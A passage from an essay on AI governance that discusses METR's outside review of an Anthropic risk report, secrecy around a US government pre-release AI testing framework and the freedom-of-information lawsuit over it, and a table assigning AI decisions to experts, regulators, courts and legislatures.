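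In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the early-warning threshold had been passed by then. Without an outside review, nobody outside the company would have known how close the judgment was, which is the weakness of a limit that a company both sets and measures.

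METR's independence is open to question, since an evaluator that wants access again has a reason to be gentle, but its record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey with badly framed questions. METR also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. A second evaluator with the same access would help further, especially if someone other than the company chose it.

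Secrecy weakens the urgency argument too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's findings as a sign that time is running out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He may well be right. But if the public must give up its say because time is short, it has a strong claim to see the evidence about how much time is left, or to have someone it trusts see it.

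### The American testing framework

The American government has given outsiders much less. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. However, it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

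Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the records on 7 August and then sued for them, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* revealed the framework only "very partly". The organisation then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms given to companies for joining a related clearinghouse, the identity of the government's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all this.

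Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government did so despite an agreement with the organisation in September.

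The government had finished the framework three months earlier, so the need to act quickly can't explain its refusal to release it. The danger of disclosure might explain part of the refusal. To withhold the seven-page framework, the government cited three exemptions from the freedom of information law, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within the government. The first could apply to details of how officials test a model's ability to attack computer networks. The third usually protects officials' frank advice to each other, which is a separate concern from public safety.

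The government could keep its test methods secret and still publish which models the framework covers, how much risk is acceptable, who decides, and what happens when a model fails. Publishing the framework's legal basis also seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. If these rules were secret, outsiders could not judge whether the limits are sensible or whether officials keep to them, and an assembly could not review the officials' decisions later.

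Some checks are possible without publication. The judge in the lawsuit can read the documents privately and decide whether the exemptions apply, although courts tend to defer to the government on national security. A legislature could also give a few independent evaluators full access and require them to report publicly on whether the officials followed their own rules.

### Dividing up the decisions

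The largest decision about AI may be whether to build systems that can match people at every kind of mental work. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, object that a few people at a few companies are making this choice for everyone. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to restrain. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control, since a company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask. Their objection is mainly about who has the right to choose, but it also bears on the quality of the decision, because the people now choosing have billions of dollars at stake and no special knowledge of what everyone else would want.

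The table applies the arguments about predictability, local knowledge, values, delay and secrecy to particular decisions. It assumes that the public can replace the legislature and that the legislature can replace the experts it appoints.

| Decision | Who should decide | Who should advise | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model resists a known attack | A small team of technical testers | Testers of earlier models | Skill carries over from one model to the next, and anyone competent can repeat the test |
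| How likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon | Biologists and security specialists with full access | A second team that uses different methods | The public can't observe this risk, and the details are dangerous to publish |
| How much catastrophic risk is acceptable | The legislature, after a citizens' assembly | Risk analysts, ethicists and people from other countries | This is a value judgement, and people can make it before any emergency |
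| Whether a particular model is within the limit | An expert regulator that gives reasons | The company and outside evaluators | The limit already settles the main question of values, so a quick technical decision is enough |
| Whether to suspend a model that seems to be causing serious harm | A named official, for a short fixed period | Technical specialists and the organisations under attack | Delay is costly, and officials can usually reverse a suspension |
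| Whether officials used emergency powers properly | A court on the law, and an assembly on whether the limits need changing | Evaluators who have seen the secret evidence | Officials should not judge themselves, and there is time to be thorough |
| Whether a welfare agency or hospital should keep using an AI system | The institution, subject to an independent body that can suspend the system | The people it affects and front-line staff | They often notice errors first, but need some power to make the institution respond |
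| Which test results stay secret | An independent reviewer with full access | Security specialists and the company | Whoever holds the information may gain by hiding it |
| Whether to build AI that can match people at all mental work | Legislatures, by treaty where possible, after wide public debate | AI researchers who disagree with each other, and citizens' assemblies | It affects everyone, may be irreversible, and depends heavily on values |
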